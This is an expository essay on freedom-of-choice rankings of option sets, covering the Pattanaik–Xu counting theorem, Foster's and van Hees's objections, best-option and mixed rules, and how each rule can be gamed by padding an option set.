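# Measuring Freedom by the Size of the Option Set, and Whether Such Measures Can Be Gamed

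## Option sets, and what it means to game a measure of them

Economists usually judge how well people are doing by outcomes such as what they earn, what they buy and how long they live. Since the 1980s a smaller group of economists and philosophers has tried to measure how free people are by looking at what they could have chosen as well as what they did choose. They want exact rules for deciding when one range of alternatives gives more freedom than another. In their survey of this work, *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) credit Peter Jones and Robert Sugden with the earliest axiomatic treatment they know of, from 1982. Nearly a decade later, several writers, including Pattanaik, worked through many of the same ideas without knowing that Jones and Sugden had already done so.

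An option set, which the literature more often calls an opportunity set or a menu, consists of the mutually exclusive options from which a person can choose exactly one. For example, if Ana can get to work by train, bus or bicycle on a given morning, her option set is {train, bus, bicycle}. The options are mutually exclusive because she makes the trip once, and each is in the set because she would get it if she chose it. A taxi she cannot afford is not in the set, even if taxis are available.

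A freedom ranking is a rule for deciding which of two option sets offers at least as much freedom. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, requires only that every set offer at least as much freedom as itself, and that if set A offers at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. The rule need not rank every pair of sets. For example, a rule might rank A at least as high as B only when A contains everything in B. Under that rule, Ana has less freedom after someone steals her bicycle, but {train, bus} and {bicycle, car} are not ranked against each other. The counting rule, which Pattanaik and Xu (1990) derived from three axioms, ranks any two finite sets by the number of options in each.

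All of this takes the option set as given and ignores how it came about. Barberà and his co-authors imagine a man whose possible careers do not include professional football. He has arguably lost more freedom if the state bars black players than if a physical handicap keeps him out, but his option set is the same in both cases. Foster gives a similar example in which Jill, a new graduate, becomes a teacher after her society has ruled out her first choice, civil engineering, as unsuitable for women. Following the economist Amartya Sen, he distinguishes the "process" aspect of freedom, which concerns how someone came to a choice, from the "opportunity" aspect, which concerns what the option set contains and is the only aspect that freedom rankings cover.

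### How good a set is, and how much freedom it gives

Suppose Ana prefers the train to the bus, and compare three sets: {train}, {bus} and {train, bus}.

If all that matters is the journey she ends up making, then {train} and {train, bus} are equally good, because she takes the train either way, and both beat {bus}. This is the best-option rule (economists call it the indirect-utility rule), which ranks sets only by the chooser's most preferred option in each. If the question is only how much freedom she has, another order looks natural. {train, bus} comes first, with {train} and {bus} tied below it, since a person with one option has no choice. Somebody who cares about both things might put {train, bus} above {train}, and {train} above {bus}. The right order depends on what one wants to know, and Barberà and colleagues lay out these three and three more without declaring a winner.

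People easily confuse the two questions. In *Freedom of Choice*, a lecture to the European Economic Association, Sen (1987) complained of economists who assume that a person's freedom cannot have changed unless the person's choice changed too. He called this a non sequitur. How much freedom someone has, how much that freedom contributes to their well-being, and how much weight it deserves when we judge a society are separate matters. So we can consistently hold that Ana lost some freedom when the bus company folded and that the loss did her no harm.

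Whether such a loss matters depends on why one values options. Their value may be instrumental, meaning that they help a person get what she wants. Most of modern economics values options this way. Sen illustrates this with the budget set, which contains all the bundles of goods that a consumer can afford. If she loses every bundle except the one she was going to buy, a standard economist will judge her exactly as well off as before.

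The economist David Kreps formalised a more generous instrumental view in 1979. If Ana does not know what she will want next month, or whether the trains will be running, the bus is worth having, like insurance, even if she never boards it. Its value still comes only from the chance that she will want it.

On the other view, having a choice is valuable in itself. Sen suggests that choosing may be one of the activities that make up a good life. Barberà and colleagues cite the philosopher Robert Nozick, who holds that people give meaning to their lives by shaping them according to an overall plan. They also discuss two arguments that go back to John Stuart Mill and don't fit easily into either view. One is that free choices keep a society diverse, and the other is that choosing exercises and develops human faculties. The survey classes both as consequentialist because they treat choice as a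 means, though the ends are much broader than Ana getting the journey she prefers.

These distinctions affect how a measure should treat an option nobody wants. Such an option adds nothing instrumentally, and it adds nothing on Mill's argument about faculties either, because choosing between a good apple and a rotten one, the survey's example, hardly exercises anyone's faculties. Anyone who wants to count the rotten apple needs another reason. Perhaps choice has a value of its own that does not depend on what is on offer. Or perhaps the rotten apple adds freedom, but freedom of no value, a claim Barberà and colleagues consider perfectly intelligible.

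### From what people achieve to what they could have achieved

Sen came to option sets by finding fault with other ways of comparing people. One way is to compare the goods they own, but two people with identical bicycles are not equally able to get about if one of them is disabled. This is a reason to compare what people manage to do and be with their goods, such as whether they are well nourished or can move around. Sen calls these functionings. But functionings leave out what a person could have done instead. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, and a record of how much each eats does not show that only the person fasting could have eaten.

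Sen proposed to assess people by their capabilities, meaning the combinations of functionings from which they can choose. A capability set is an option set in which the options are ways of living. He also suggested a notation that records the alternatives along with the choice. If Ana chooses *x* from the set *S*, her choice is written *x*/*S*. This distinguishes taking the train when the bus was running from taking it when there was no other way to get to work.

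Sometimes an achievement is a good guide to the options behind it. Sen uses life expectancy as an indicator of the freedom to live a long life, reasoning that nearly everybody who has the option of living longer takes it. In his figures for 1984, South Africa had a gross national product of $2,340 per head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka had $360 and 70 years. But the inference only works for options that almost nobody turns down, so it fails for fasting and would fail for Ana's bicycle.

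In practice, researchers have mostly measured achievements. Silva-Leander (2011), in *On the Possibility of Measuring Freedom*, observed that nobody had yet measured a capability set, more than three decades after Sen first set out the approach. The best-known applications, such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, still record what people have achieved. Capability sets are hard to measure because no one can directly observe an option that a person did not take. An onlooker at the station can see Ana board the train, but cannot see that she could have cycled. Researchers therefore have to infer the missing options from some model of how people behave. Silva-Leander thinks this defeats the purpose, because Sen's complaint was that people do not behave as predictably as such models require. He proposes giving up on counting opportunities and studying how autonomously people decide.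 Even if one rejects that proposal, any reported option set is hard to check because most of it consists of things that did not happen.

### Gaming a measure, and three ways to pad a set

A proxy is something people measure because the thing they care about is hard to measure. The number of ways to get to work could be a fair proxy for commuters' freedom of movement if places with many routes also tend to have useful ones. It may stop being one once somebody's pay depends on the number.

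This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original version, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it to control things. The best-known version, which *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits to Strathern, is that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

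Goodhart's law describes a tendency whose strength varies. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), pushing harder on a proxy can keep helping, stop helping or do harm, depending on how often the gap between the proxy and the real goal is extremely large. The cost of manipulating the proxy also matters. In *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model a statistician who fits a prediction rule to unmanipulated data, after which people alter the inputs at a known cost to themselves. Cost should matter for options too, since a tram line takes years and a great deal of money to add, while an extra entry on a leaflet is nearly free.

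An optimizer is any person, institution or AI system that acts to make a stated score as high as possible. Suppose Ana's city pays its transport office a bonus for each additional way to work that residents have. The office might earn the bonus by building the tram, or by padding, which means raising the measure by adding options that are worthless, duplicate or unavailable.

- A **worthless option** is one that nobody in the relevant group would have reason to choose from the set. The office could launch a second bus that follows the route of the first, charges double and takes three hours. Worthlessness depends on the rest of the set: in a town with no other transport, the same bus would be a lifeline.
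- A **duplicate option** differs from one already in the set only in ways that do not matter to the choice. The office could list the 7:40 train twice, once for passengers who sit in the front carriages and once for those who sit in the rear. Whether the difference matters can itself depend on the person. If only the front carriages had a ramp, it would matter to someone in a wheelchair.
- An **unavailable option** is on the list, but the person cannot get it by choosing it. The office could advertise cycle hire at Ana's station and never put any bicycles there.

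Strictly speaking, an unavailable option is not in the option set, so listing one falsifies the report without changing the set. An inspector who went to the station would discover this, but would also find the three-hour bus running on time and both ends of the 7:40 open to passengers. To discount those, somebody has to judge which options are worth having, or which are really different.

Even what counts as available can be disputed. Sen quotes the economist Frank Knight, who thought it a misuse of words to describe a man who cannot afford something as deprived of freedom. Knight said the man lacks power. A transport office that used "freedom" as Knight did could honestly keep the taxi on Ana's list even though she cannot afford it. Defining an option as something a person can have by choosing it excludes the taxi, though someone still has to check what Ana can afford.

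Freedom rankings also tend to be monotonic, meaning that enlarging an option set never reduces the freedom it offers, which makes padding tempting. Under a monotonic rule, adding the three-hour bus can never lower the transport office's score. Arlegi and Dimitrov (2005), in *On freedom, lack of information and the preference for easy choices*, point out that the rules in the earlier literature are all monotonic. They had in mind supermarket shelves crowded with unfamiliar brands, and they proposed several rules under which options that the chooser knows too little about can count against a set.

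Measures of achievement can also be gamed. If the city paid its bonus for punctual arrivals, the office could cancel every service except the 6:10 train, and nearly everyone who still travelled would get to work on time. A measure based on option sets would fall, because Ana would have fewer ways to travel and would lose the one she likes best. Sen claimed much the same advantage when he distinguished fasting from starving. But the office could still try to raise its score by adding options to the list. Does moving from achievements to option sets prevent gaming, then, or only change which kind works?

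## Counting options: the Pattanaik–Xu theorem

Paying a transport office for each additional way to work puts the counting rule into practice. Hardly anyone who has thought about freedom believes that it depends only on the number of options, but economists still discuss the rule because of a short theorem published more than thirty years ago. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that anyone who accepts three mild-looking conditions on a freedom ranking has to rank option sets by the number of options alone.

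Let X be the finite set of all options, and let A and B be option sets drawn from X, each with at least one option. A ≽ B means that A offers at least as much freedom as B, A ≻ B means that A offers more, and A ∼ B means that they offer the same. A ∪ {x} is A with the option x added. Like any freedom ranking, ≽ must be transitive but need not compare every pair of sets.

### The three axioms

- *Indifference between no-choice situations.* For any options x and y, {x} ∼ {y}. Someone with a single option has no choice at all, whatever that option happens to be, so all one-option sets offer the same freedom.
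- *Strict monotonicity.* For any two different options x and y, {x, y} ≻ {x}. Having two options gives more freedom than having only one of them.
- *Independence.* For any sets A and B, and any option x that is in neither, A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both sets keeps their order, and so does taking it away again.

Strict monotonicity covers only the step from one option to two. Showing that a tenth way to work adds anything to the other nine also requires independence, which extends comparisons between small sets to larger ones.

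Some economists reject even the step from one option to two. In *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse*, Gekker and Piggins (2009) imagine a diner who has never eaten monkfish and doesn't know how it compares with the other dishes. If the restaurant picks her meal at random, with chances she does not know, she may well prefer a menu without monkfish. But Ana gets an option from her set only if she chooses it, so she can avoid the monkfish. Gekker and Piggins grant that monotonicity seems reasonable if the aim is to measure how much choice a set offers. They object to using it to measure how good the set is for the person.

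Pattanaik and Xu proved that the counting rule is the only transitive ranking that satisfies all three axioms. Under this rule, A ≽ B exactly when |A| ≥ |B|, where |A| is the number of options in A.

### The proof

The counting rule satisfies the axioms because all one-option sets have the same size, two is more than one, and adding an option to each of two sets leaves the difference between their sizes unchanged. Proving that no other ranking satisfies them takes two steps.

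**Sets of equal size tie.** The proof is by induction, adding one option at a time. One-option sets tie by the axiom of indifference between no-choice situations. Now suppose that all sets with n options tie, and let A and B be two different sets with n + 1 options each.

If A and B share an option x, removing it from both leaves two sets of n options each, so these sets tie. By independence, they still tie when x is added back to both, so A ∼ B.

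If A and B have nothing in common, the proof uses a third set, M, formed by replacing one option in B with an option from A. M also has n + 1 options, and it shares at least one with each of A and B. By the argument for overlapping sets, A ∼ M and M ∼ B, so A ∼ B by transitivity.

**Adding an option always increases freedom.** For any set B, any option x in B and any option y outside B, strict monotonicity gives {x, y} ≻ {x}. The other members of B can then be added to both sides, one at a time. Independence preserves the strict order at each addition, because the enlarged sets could tie only if the smaller sets had tied. Once all the members have been added, B ∪ {y} ≻ B.

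Now let A be any set with more options than B, whether or not the two sets overlap. Some subset of A has the same number of options as B, so it ties with B. Adding the remaining options of A one at a time increases freedom at each step, so A ≻ B, which completes the proof.

Ana's commute illustrates the steps. The sets {train, bus} and {bicycle, car} share no options, but each shares one with {train, car}. Since {bus} ∼ {car}, adding the train to both gives {train, bus} ∼ {train, car}. Since {train} ∼ {bicycle}, adding the car to both gives {train, car} ∼ {bicycle, car}. So {train, bus} ∼ {bicycle, car}.

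Sets of three options, such as {train, bus, tram} and {bicycle, car, scooter}, can be compared through the intermediate set {train, car, scooter}. All two-option sets have already been shown to tie, so {bus, tram} ∼ {car, scooter}, and adding the train to both gives {train, bus, tram} ∼ {train, car, scooter}. Likewise, {train, car} ∼ {bicycle, car}, and adding the scooter to both gives {train, car, scooter} ∼ {bicycle, car, scooter}. By transitivity, the two original sets tie.

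Three options beat two. Adding the train to both sides of {bus, tram} ≻ {bus} gives {train, bus, tram} ≻ {train, bus}. Since {train, bus} ties with {bicycle, car}, the set {train, bus, tram} beats {bicycle, car} too.

Ranking sets only when one contains the other leaves {train, bus} and {bicycle, car} unranked. Under the counting rule they tie, and every other pair of finite sets can also be compared. This completeness isn't assumed but follows from treating all one-option sets as equal, which makes any option exchangeable for any other, and then building the other comparisons from such exchanges.

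### Which axiom does the work

Foster tested the theorem by weakening its axioms. Replacing strict monotonicity with the weaker requirement that a second option never reduces freedom allows only one other ranking, the trivial one on which all sets offer equal freedom. The strictness of that axiom therefore matters little, except to rule out this ranking, which nobody wants.

The independence axiom matters more. Foster accepts that adding the same option to two sets should not upset their order, but not that removing a shared option must also preserve it. Suppose someone thinks two ways of getting to work are enough, and that a third adds no freedom. She ranks {train, bus} above {train}. If a bicycle is added to both sets, she ranks them equally, because each now has at least two options. Her view is coherent, but the full independence axiom excludes it, since a tie between the larger sets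 forces a tie between the smaller ones.

If we keep only the half of independence that Foster accepts, along with the weaker monotonicity, a family of rankings remains possible. Each counts options up to some cap and treats all sets at or above the cap as equal. A cap of one makes every set tie, and a cap as large as the whole list gives plain counting. A cap of five would limit how much Ana's transport office could gain by padding her list, but until she had five listed ways to get to work, a duplicate would still count as much as a new tram line.

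Through all these changes Foster kept indifference between no-choice situations, and he concludes that this axiom is responsible for the result. His explanation can be put in terms of weights. A row of ones and zeros can represent each option set, with a one for each option the set contains and a zero for each it lacks. The counting rule adds up the row. A more general rule would give each option its own weight and add up the weights of the options in the set, so that a tram might count for more than a three-hour bus. But indifference between no-choice situations requires all one-option sets to tie, so all the weights have to be equal.

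Anyone who wants options to count for different amounts must first deny that a person who can only take the train has exactly as much freedom as a person who can only take the three-hour bus. The claim that they are equally free is less absurd than it sounds, since neither has a choice. It becomes hard to defend only when one builds a complete measure of freedom on it.

### What can be said for counting

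Foster introduces the counting rule with an old joke about academic officials who can count but can't read. The joke contains a defence of the rule, because someone who can't, or shouldn't, judge which options are good can still count them. A government that counted its citizens' options would not have to decide whether teaching is a better career than engineering, and it could not give an option less weight because officials disapproved of it.

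Unlike the best-option rule, counting also reflects how much choice a menu offers. In an example from Gekker and Piggins, a diner who likes steak best can have a menu with only steak or a menu with monkfish, lamb, risotto and salad. Counting ranks the second menu higher because it has four dishes instead of one, even though the best-option rule favours the steak.

A more surprising argument links the number of options to how well a person can expect to do. In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2026) suppose that a person is equally likely to rank the possible outcomes in any order. They prove that she is then at least as likely with a larger menu as with a smaller one to get one of her top two outcomes, one of her top three, and so on down the list.

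For example, suppose there are six conceivable ways to get to work, and Ana can use two of them. The chance that her favourite is among them is one in three, and a third option would raise it to one in two. Her chance of having at least one of her two favourites would rise from 60 to 80 per cent. These chances depend only on how many options she has. Counting would therefore be a sensible way for an observer who knew nothing about Ana or the options to estimate how well they served her.

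But observers are rarely that ignorant. The argument assumes that the three-hour bus is as likely to be Ana's favourite as the train, and everybody in her city knows that it isn't. The assumption of random preferences fails worst for the options that a transport office would add to earn its bonus, because the office would have an incentive to pick whatever was cheapest to provide.

Foster reaches a similar verdict. If the options really are indistinguishable, he argues, counting can't be faulted for ignoring their quality, because there is no other information to use. But once information about preferences is available, defenders of counting must explain why they discard it. That seems right, and it means the theorem is more convincing as an account of what one can do with very little information than of what freedom is.

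### The train and the two cars

Pattanaik and Xu did not think they had found the correct measure of freedom. They called their three axioms plausible, but the rule that follows from them the "naive principle of simply counting". Van Hees writes in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (2004) that they regarded the result as "a sort of impossibility theorem". On that reading, anyone who finds the counting rule too crude must give up or weaken at least one of the axioms.

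The axiom they suggested giving up was independence, and their reason was an example about transport. Start with {train} and {blue car}. Each contains one option, so they tie. Now add a red car to both. By independence the enlarged sets tie as well:

{train, red car} ∼ {blue car, red car}.

Counting options ranks {train, red car} equal to {blue car, red car}, which looks wrong. Someone who can take the train or drive has a real choice about how to travel, while someone with two cars can only choose the colour. The red car therefore adds a lot to {train} and next to nothing to {blue car}. But independence requires that adding the same new option to any two sets preserve their order, so the option's contribution cannot depend on what is already there. A near-duplicate counts as much as an option unlike anything else in the set.

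Van Hees made the hidden assumption explicit. He supposed that we can measure the distance between any two options, and that similar options are close together. He then replaced independence with a version in which the effect of a new option depends on its distance from each set. Under this version, if {train} and {blue car} tie, adding a red car to both leaves them tied only if the red car is as far from the train as from the blue car. Under the counting rule, the sets always remain tied, whichever options one picks. The rule can therefore satisfy the new axiom only if all options are equally far apart, which would make a red car as different from a blue car as from a train.

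Not everyone blames independence. Van Hees reports that one group of writers, following Sen, blames the neglect of preferences, while another keeps preferences out and tries to measure how similar the options are. Dropping independence alone would not stop a duplicate from adding to measured freedom, because under strict monotonicity {blue car, red car} offers more freedom than {blue car}. The red car would no longer have to add as much as a train would, but it would still have to add something. For it to add nothing, one must also weaken monotonicity or count the two cars as one option.

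### One option or many

The last way out looks simplest, but it requires someone to decide what counts as one option. If a red car and a blue car are the same option for the purpose of getting to work, then {blue car, red car} contains one option, and the problem disappears. The theorem doesn't help with that decision, because it starts from a list of options that are already distinct.

Suppose Ana can get to work only by train, while her brother Luis can take a bus or ride a bicycle. If we measure freedom by counting options, Luis has more freedom, because he has two options and Ana has one. But if the train has eight carriages and we count each as a separate option, Ana has eight options and more freedom than Luis, even though neither person's situation has changed. We could then put Luis ahead again by counting each bus seat and each bicycle route separately.

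The axioms do not determine which description to use. Counting is the only transitive ranking that satisfies them on each list, but the two counts give different answers about who is freer. Whether a situation offers no choice also depends on the list. Ana has no choice if "the train" is one option, but many options if each carriage is listed separately.

Drawing a finer distinction is not always a mistake. Rubinstein and Salant point out that one person may think of a red triangle as a triangle and another as a red object. A person who attends only to colour sees a red triangle and a red square as one option, while a person who attends to shape sees two.

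A version of this problem arises in the theory of action. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who moves his arm and thereby works a pump, fills a house's water supply and poisons the people inside, and she asked whether he has done four things or one. On the coarse-grained view, he has done one thing that we can describe in several ways. *Act individuation and basic acts* illustrates this view with someone who flips a switch and turns on a light. Others hold that each description refers to a separate act.

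Anyone who wants to count options has good reason to take the coarse-grained view, which treats different descriptions of the same movement as one option. Otherwise Ana's option of taking the train would also count as the separate options of spending four pounds and wearing out a seat. But the coarse-grained view still counts sitting in the front carriage and sitting in the rear one as two options, because they are different movements.

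Turning the count into a proportion doesn't help either. In 1983 the philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed dividing the number of listed actions that a person is free to do by the total number on the list. Someone who is free to do two out of four listed actions scores one half. If we split one of those two actions into two, she is free to do three out of five, and her score rises to three fifths.

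### Carter's physical units

Ian Carter, a philosopher who thinks we can measure freedom without judging what options are worth, has given the most developed reply. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), he describes actions physically, by where and when they take place, and measures how much action is open to a person in equal units of space and time. Nobody can then raise a score by describing the same movement in new words. Using smaller units would capture finer differences, but it would do so for everyone's movements alike.

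This works well for two examples from Ana's city. If the office prints the 7:40 train twice on its leaflet, the second entry adds nothing, because there is only one train to board. Driving a red car to work involves the same movements as driving a blue one, so the second car adds little or nothing, and nobody has to decide whether colour matters.

The front and rear carriages are a harder case. They are in different places, so if the units are small enough to distinguish the two ends of the platform, going to each carriage counts as a separate movement. Larger units would merge these movements, but they would also merge going to the pharmacy with going to the bookshop next door, and it may matter a good deal to Ana whether she can reach both.

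A small movement can also make a large difference. The boxes for two parties on a ballot paper may be only two centimetres apart, so a measure based on where the pencil goes would count the voter as having hardly any choice. The measure could include the physical effects of each vote, but it would then require a forecast of what each party would do in office and lose the simplicity that made it attractive.

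In physical terms, the three-hour bus is at least as good an addition as the first bus, because it takes up as much space and much more time. Carter could accept this, since he holds that any option has some value as freedom, but a city that wanted useful transport could not. The physical approach makes padding harder, because an office would have to move vehicles and open land instead of printing leaflets. But an office could still pad the option set by opening a vast empty car park, which residents could walk across in any number of directions.

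Counting also works poorly when there are infinitely many options. If Ana can leave at any moment between seven and eight, she has infinitely many departure times, and an extra half hour does not make the number larger in any useful sense. Budget sets raise the same difficulty for economists, since a consumer can usually divide her money in infinitely many ways. One solution is to measure the length, area or volume of the set, but the result again depends on how one describes the options. Suppose one person can drive at any speed between 20 and 40 miles an hour, and another at any speed between 60 and 90. The second has the wider range of speeds, but the first has the wider range of travel times. Over 60 miles, the first can take anywhere from 90 minutes to three hours, while the second can take only 40 to 60 minutes.

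### Measuring the range instead

An early alternative to counting options ranks sets by how widely their options are spread. Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of Choice: A Comparison of Different Rankings of Opportunity Sets*, compared this range ranking with the counting rule and worked out ways to settle conflicts between the two. The range ranking treats each option as a point in a space whose dimensions are the options' measurable features. As van Hees describes it, a set offers more freedom the larger its convex hull, which for points on a flat surface is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all of them.

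Near-duplicates no longer add much, since two points close together barely widen the band. But points inside the band add nothing. Van Hees objects with an example about free speech. Suppose one country allows only the most extreme left-wing and right-wing opinions, and another also allows many positions in between. The range ranking gives both countries the same freedom of speech. Klemisch-Ahlert accepted this consequence, holding that this kind of freedom depends chiefly on the extreme opinions a person may express. Van Hees replies that many Western countries permit every position except the far right. Her ranking would give them less freedom of speech than a country that permitted only the two extremes, which is very hard to believe.

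The ranking would also give the transport office bad incentives. Suppose we describe each way to work by its price and duration. The train costs £4 and takes 40 minutes, while the bus costs £2 and takes an hour. A new tram that costs £3 and takes 50 minutes lies exactly on the line between them, so it adds nothing to the range, even though it would suit a commuter who has £3 to spend and less than an hour to travel. The second bus, which costs £4 and takes three hours, lies far from that line, so adding it expands the range to a large triangle. If the office's bonus depended on range, it would therefore run the worst bus it could and not build the tram.

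### Counting what a person can bring about

Basteck and Lojkine return to counting, but apply it to mechanisms, which are rules that turn several people's reported preferences into an outcome, such as a voting system or a procedure for assigning school places. They consider only mechanisms in which nobody can gain by misreporting. They count the outcomes on a person's menu, which are those she could bring about by changing her own report while everyone else's stayed the same. Choosing from an ordinary option set is the simplest case, with only one person reporting.

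Suppose three people take turns to pick from three objects. The first has three options, the second has two and the third must take what remains. In a yes-or-no vote, someone whose vote decides the result has two outcomes on her menu and everybody else has one. If she doesn't know how the others will vote, the expected size of her menu is one plus the probability that her vote is decisive. This connects the counting rule to the standard measures of voting power, which are probabilities of being decisive. Options that exist only on paper are not counted, because the menu contains only what the mechanism would actually deliver.

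To deal with duplicates, Basteck and Lojkine treat two outcomes as one if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference ordering the model allows her. For example, there are six ways to give three objects to three people, one each, but if each person cares only about her own object, she has only three distinct outcomes. Basteck and Lojkine say this "partially" answers the objection about the two cars.

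"Partially" is accurate because the model can't count the red car as a small addition to the blue one. If it allows no preferences about colour, the two cars become a single option. If it allows even one ordering in which colour matters slightly, they become two options and each counts in full. The argument from random preferences, which gave counting some support, allows every strict ordering of the outcomes, so it can merge two cars only if someone has already decided that they are the same outcome.

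Whether the three-hour bus counts also depends on which preferences the model allows. Since nobody gains by misreporting in these mechanisms, every option on Ana's menu must be her best available option, or tied for best, under at least one allowed preference ordering. If every allowed ordering puts the train above the bus, the bus never appears on a menu that includes the train, and the office gains nothing by running it. But Basteck and Lojkine's theorems about freedom and welfare require that each relevant outcome come first in some allowed ordering. Once the model includes a commuter who would rather spend three hours on a bus than travel any other way, the bus counts as much as the train.

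## Weighting options by the chooser's own preferences

Under the counting rule, a set of three options that the chooser would call great, terrific and wonderful offers the same freedom as a set of three that she would call bad, awful and dismal. Sen raised this objection to counting in 1990, and the six adjectives come from Foster's version of it. In Sen's view, people's freedom depends partly on how they value their options, so the counting rule leaves out something essential.

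Someone who measures freedom by counting options can reply that a set of dreadful options gives as much freedom as an equally large set of good ones, but that this freedom has no value. That reply doesn't help anyone decide which set to provide.

If the dreadful set offers less freedom than the excellent one, then presumably {dismal} offers less than {wonderful}. This contradicts the axiom that all one-option sets offer equal freedom, which Foster saw as the source of the counting rule. He replaces it with an axiom called extension, which states that {x} offers at least as much freedom as {y} exactly when the chooser likes x at least as much as y.

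### The best-option rule

Write x R y when the chooser likes x at least as much as y, and suppose R ranks all the options in X from best to worst, possibly with ties. Under the best-option rule, A ≽ B exactly when A contains an option x such that x R y for every y in B. The excellent set therefore ranks above the dreadful one, even if the dreadful set grows to a hundred options.

Foster derives the rule from extension, monotonicity and a condition called composition: if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and at least as much as D, then it offers at least as much as B and D put together. (He assumes only weaker versions of monotonicity and composition, for small sets, and gets full monotonicity from the half of independence that he accepts.)

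To prove this, let a be the best option in A. By extension, {a} offers at least as much freedom as any other single option in A, so by composition it offers at least as much as the whole of A. By monotonicity, A offers at least as much as {a}. Hence A ∼ {a}, and by the same argument B ∼ {b}, where b is the best option in B. Whether A or B offers more freedom therefore depends only on whether the chooser prefers a or b.

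Composition is the condition that counting violates. Counting ranks {train} equal to {bus} and to {tram}, but ranks {bus, tram} above {train}. Anyone who accepts composition already agrees that no number of inferior options can outweigh a better one, so the theorem will not persuade people who think the number of options matters.

The better argument for the rule is that Ana makes only one journey. Suppose she can get to work in four ways, which she ranks from best to worst as train, tram, bus, and three-hour bus. Foster scores a set by counting the options on the whole list that she likes no better than the set's best member. {train} therefore scores four, although it contains only one option, and he describes the other three as "effectively" in the set. Ana can do at least as well with the train alone as she could if she had them too.

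This works only because Ana does the choosing. Foster observes that if a mortal enemy picked from her menu, she would judge the menu by its worst option, and adding options could only hurt her.

The best-option rule also removes the incentive to pad the option set. The transport office gains nothing by running the three-hour bus or listing the 7:40 train twice.

### When only the favourite is left

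But the office also loses nothing by cancelling the other services, as long as it keeps the train, because {train} ties with {train, tram, bus}.

Jill, the graduate in Foster's example, likes civil engineering best. Suppose an official assigns her a career without consulting her and happens to pick civil engineering. Her option set contains only her favourite career, so under the best-option rule she has as much freedom as if every profession were open to her. An official who knew everyone's preferences could abolish the choice of career without reducing measured freedom.

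One defence is that the rule was meant to measure only how good a set is for the person who has it, not how much freedom it gives, and Jill does end up in the job she wanted. But the rule can get even that wrong. Sen says that he might choose to read *The Times* when he can buy any newspaper, but that if the government banned all the others he might want a different paper, or none. His ranking of *The Times* against reading nothing depends on what else is on sale. The best-option rule assumes a fixed ranking, under which the option someone picks from a large set is also the best in any smaller set that still contains it.

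Sen's notation *x*/*S*, which describes an option *x* together with the set *S* it is chosen from, can repair this. Reading *The Times* from a full newsstand and reading it under censorship become different options, and if he prefers the first, the best-option rule counts the ban as a loss. But it does so only because his preferences already include a view about how much the missing newspapers matter, which is what the measure was supposed to determine.

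### Bringing the number of options back in

An obvious compromise is to use both the best option and the number of options. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (1994), in *Ranking opportunity sets*, derived four rules of this general kind from axioms. They were ranking sets by well-being, which they took to depend both on the utility a person achieves and on the freedom she enjoys. Two of their rules use one criterion to decide and the other only to break ties:

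- *Best option first.* The set with the better best option ranks higher. If the best options are equally good, the larger set ranks higher.
- *Number first.* The larger set ranks higher. If the sets are the same size, the one with the better best option ranks higher.

These rules rank {train} and {bus, three-hour bus} differently. The rule that compares the best options first ranks {train} higher, because Ana prefers the train to either bus, while the rule that counts options first ranks the two buses higher.

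Their dominance rule ranks one set at least as high as another only if it does at least as well on both criteria, so it leaves this pair unranked. Their remaining rule, leximax, compares the two sets' best options, then the second-best if those tie, and so on. If one set runs out of options first, the other ranks higher.

Sen proposed a stricter test in 1991, under which set A ranks at least as high as set B if we can match each option in B with a different option in A that is at least as good. The three excellent options pass this test against the three dreadful ones. With five options in a strict order of preference, Foster calculates that dominance leaves about 10 per cent of comparisons undecided, while Sen's matching test leaves about 15 per cent undecided.

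The table shows which set ranks higher in three comparisons, assuming that Ana prefers the train to the bus and the bus to the three-hour bus.

| Rule | {train} or {bus, three-hour bus} | {train} or {train, three-hour bus} | {train, bus} or {train, three-hour bus} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | {bus, three-hour bus} | {train, three-hour bus} | tie |
| Best option only | {train} | tie | tie |
| Best option first | {train} | {train, three-hour bus} | tie |
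| Number first | {bus, three-hour bus} | {train, three-hour bus} | tie |
| Dominance | unranked | {train, three-hour bus} | tie |
| Leximax | {train} | {train, three-hour bus} | {train, bus} |
| Matching | unranked | {train, three-hour bus} | {train, bus} |

In the middle comparison, which matters most for padding, every rule except the pure best-option rule gives the office a higher score for running the three-hour bus alongside the train. This is the drawback of the mixed rules, which do count a loss when someone removes every option but the favourite. They don't distinguish losing a decent alternative from losing a useless one, except that leximax and the matching test take account of quality further down the list.

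Padding does less damage when sets are compared by their best option first and by number second. Extra options can then break a tie, but they can never lift a set above one with a better best option. Under the number-first rule they can, so adding a fourth dreadful option, say "wretched", to Sen's three ranks the dreadful set above the excellent one. That rule therefore meets Sen's objection only when the two sets are the same size.

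Averaging the two criteria avoids giving either one absolute priority, but it can reverse the ranking of two sets when the same option is added to both, an odd result that Foster demonstrates with numbers. Suppose set A has three options, the best of which scores 7 for quality, while set B has four options and a best score of 5. The averages of size and quality are 5 for A and 4.5 for B, so A ranks higher. Now add the same option, with a score of 8, to both sets. A's average rises to 6 and B's to 6.5, so B ranks higher. The new option is the best in both sets, so A loses its advantage in quality, while B still has one more option.

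Foster objects more broadly that all such mixtures look arbitrary until someone explains why options the chooser will certainly reject are worth anything to her. The axioms describe how each rule behaves but don't justify letting a rejected three-hour bus break a tie.

### Puppe's axiom and the averaging rules

The economist Clemens Puppe proposed a weaker axiom, preference for freedom, in 1996. As Potoms and Lauwers (2013) describe it in *Ranking opportunity sets, averaging versus preference for freedom*, every option set must contain at least one option whose removal would leave the person worse off. The other options need not matter, so removing the three-hour bus may leave the person no worse off.

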